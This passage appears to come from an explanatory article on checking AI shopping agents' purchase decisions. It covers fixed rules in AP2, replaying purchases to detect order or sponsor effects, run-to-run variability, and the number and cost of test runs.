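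Even whether a page states a term clearly can be a matter of judgment. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues had an AI model review 192 of their software's verdicts on terms such as returns and total cost, and the two agreed on only 62%. The software often mistook one clause of a policy for a separate, contradictory policy. The sample wasn't representative, so the figure doesn't give the software's overall error rate, but a scoring program could easily make the same mistake.

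AP2 already uses rules fixed in advance, though only as limits. In one of its examples, the user will accept a shoe in either red or blue. The merchant's software uses ordinary code, rather than a language model, to check that the order contains one of them. If the agent buys the red pair, "it met your conditions" is true but doesn't explain why it didn't buy the blue pair. The order in which the two pairs appeared could have decided that. A complete rule would also need a way to break ties, such as choosing the cheaper pair or picking one at random.

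### When is it worth replaying a purchase?

A tester can replay a purchase by giving the agent the saved pages again with one factor changed, and stopping it before it pays. Laboratory tests edit inputs in the same way, but a replay starts from a real order. It can show that something the agent never mentioned affected the choice, which checking the log can't do.

A single replay can mislead because choices vary from run to run. Blandfort and colleagues asked each question eight times, then repeated the whole process unchanged. Overall choice rates moved by 1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, but the most common answer changed for 1.8% of the comparisons in one test and 4.1% in another. An agent that opens several pages has more opportunities to choose differently.

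Christian and Mazor argue that replaying a model's decision can establish bias in a single case, which is impossible with people. They could read the exact probability of a one-word answer, so they knew how much a person's gender or race changed that probability in each scenario. A shopping agent clicks through many pages, so a tester usually needs repeated runs instead.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. Twenty runs of each version give a margin of error of up to about 31 percentage points. That is enough to detect the 60-point effect of order on agent A, but not a 10-point effect.

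If each run costs 50 cents, 40 runs cost $20, which is probably more than a traveller booking one $100 room would save. But if a company books 1,000 rooms a year and list order makes it overpay by $5 a room, the test could save it $5,000 a year. The company would need to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, since an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between the top and bottom rows. Replay may also be worth the expense for a single large purchase, or when a customer suspects that a sponsor influenced the agent.
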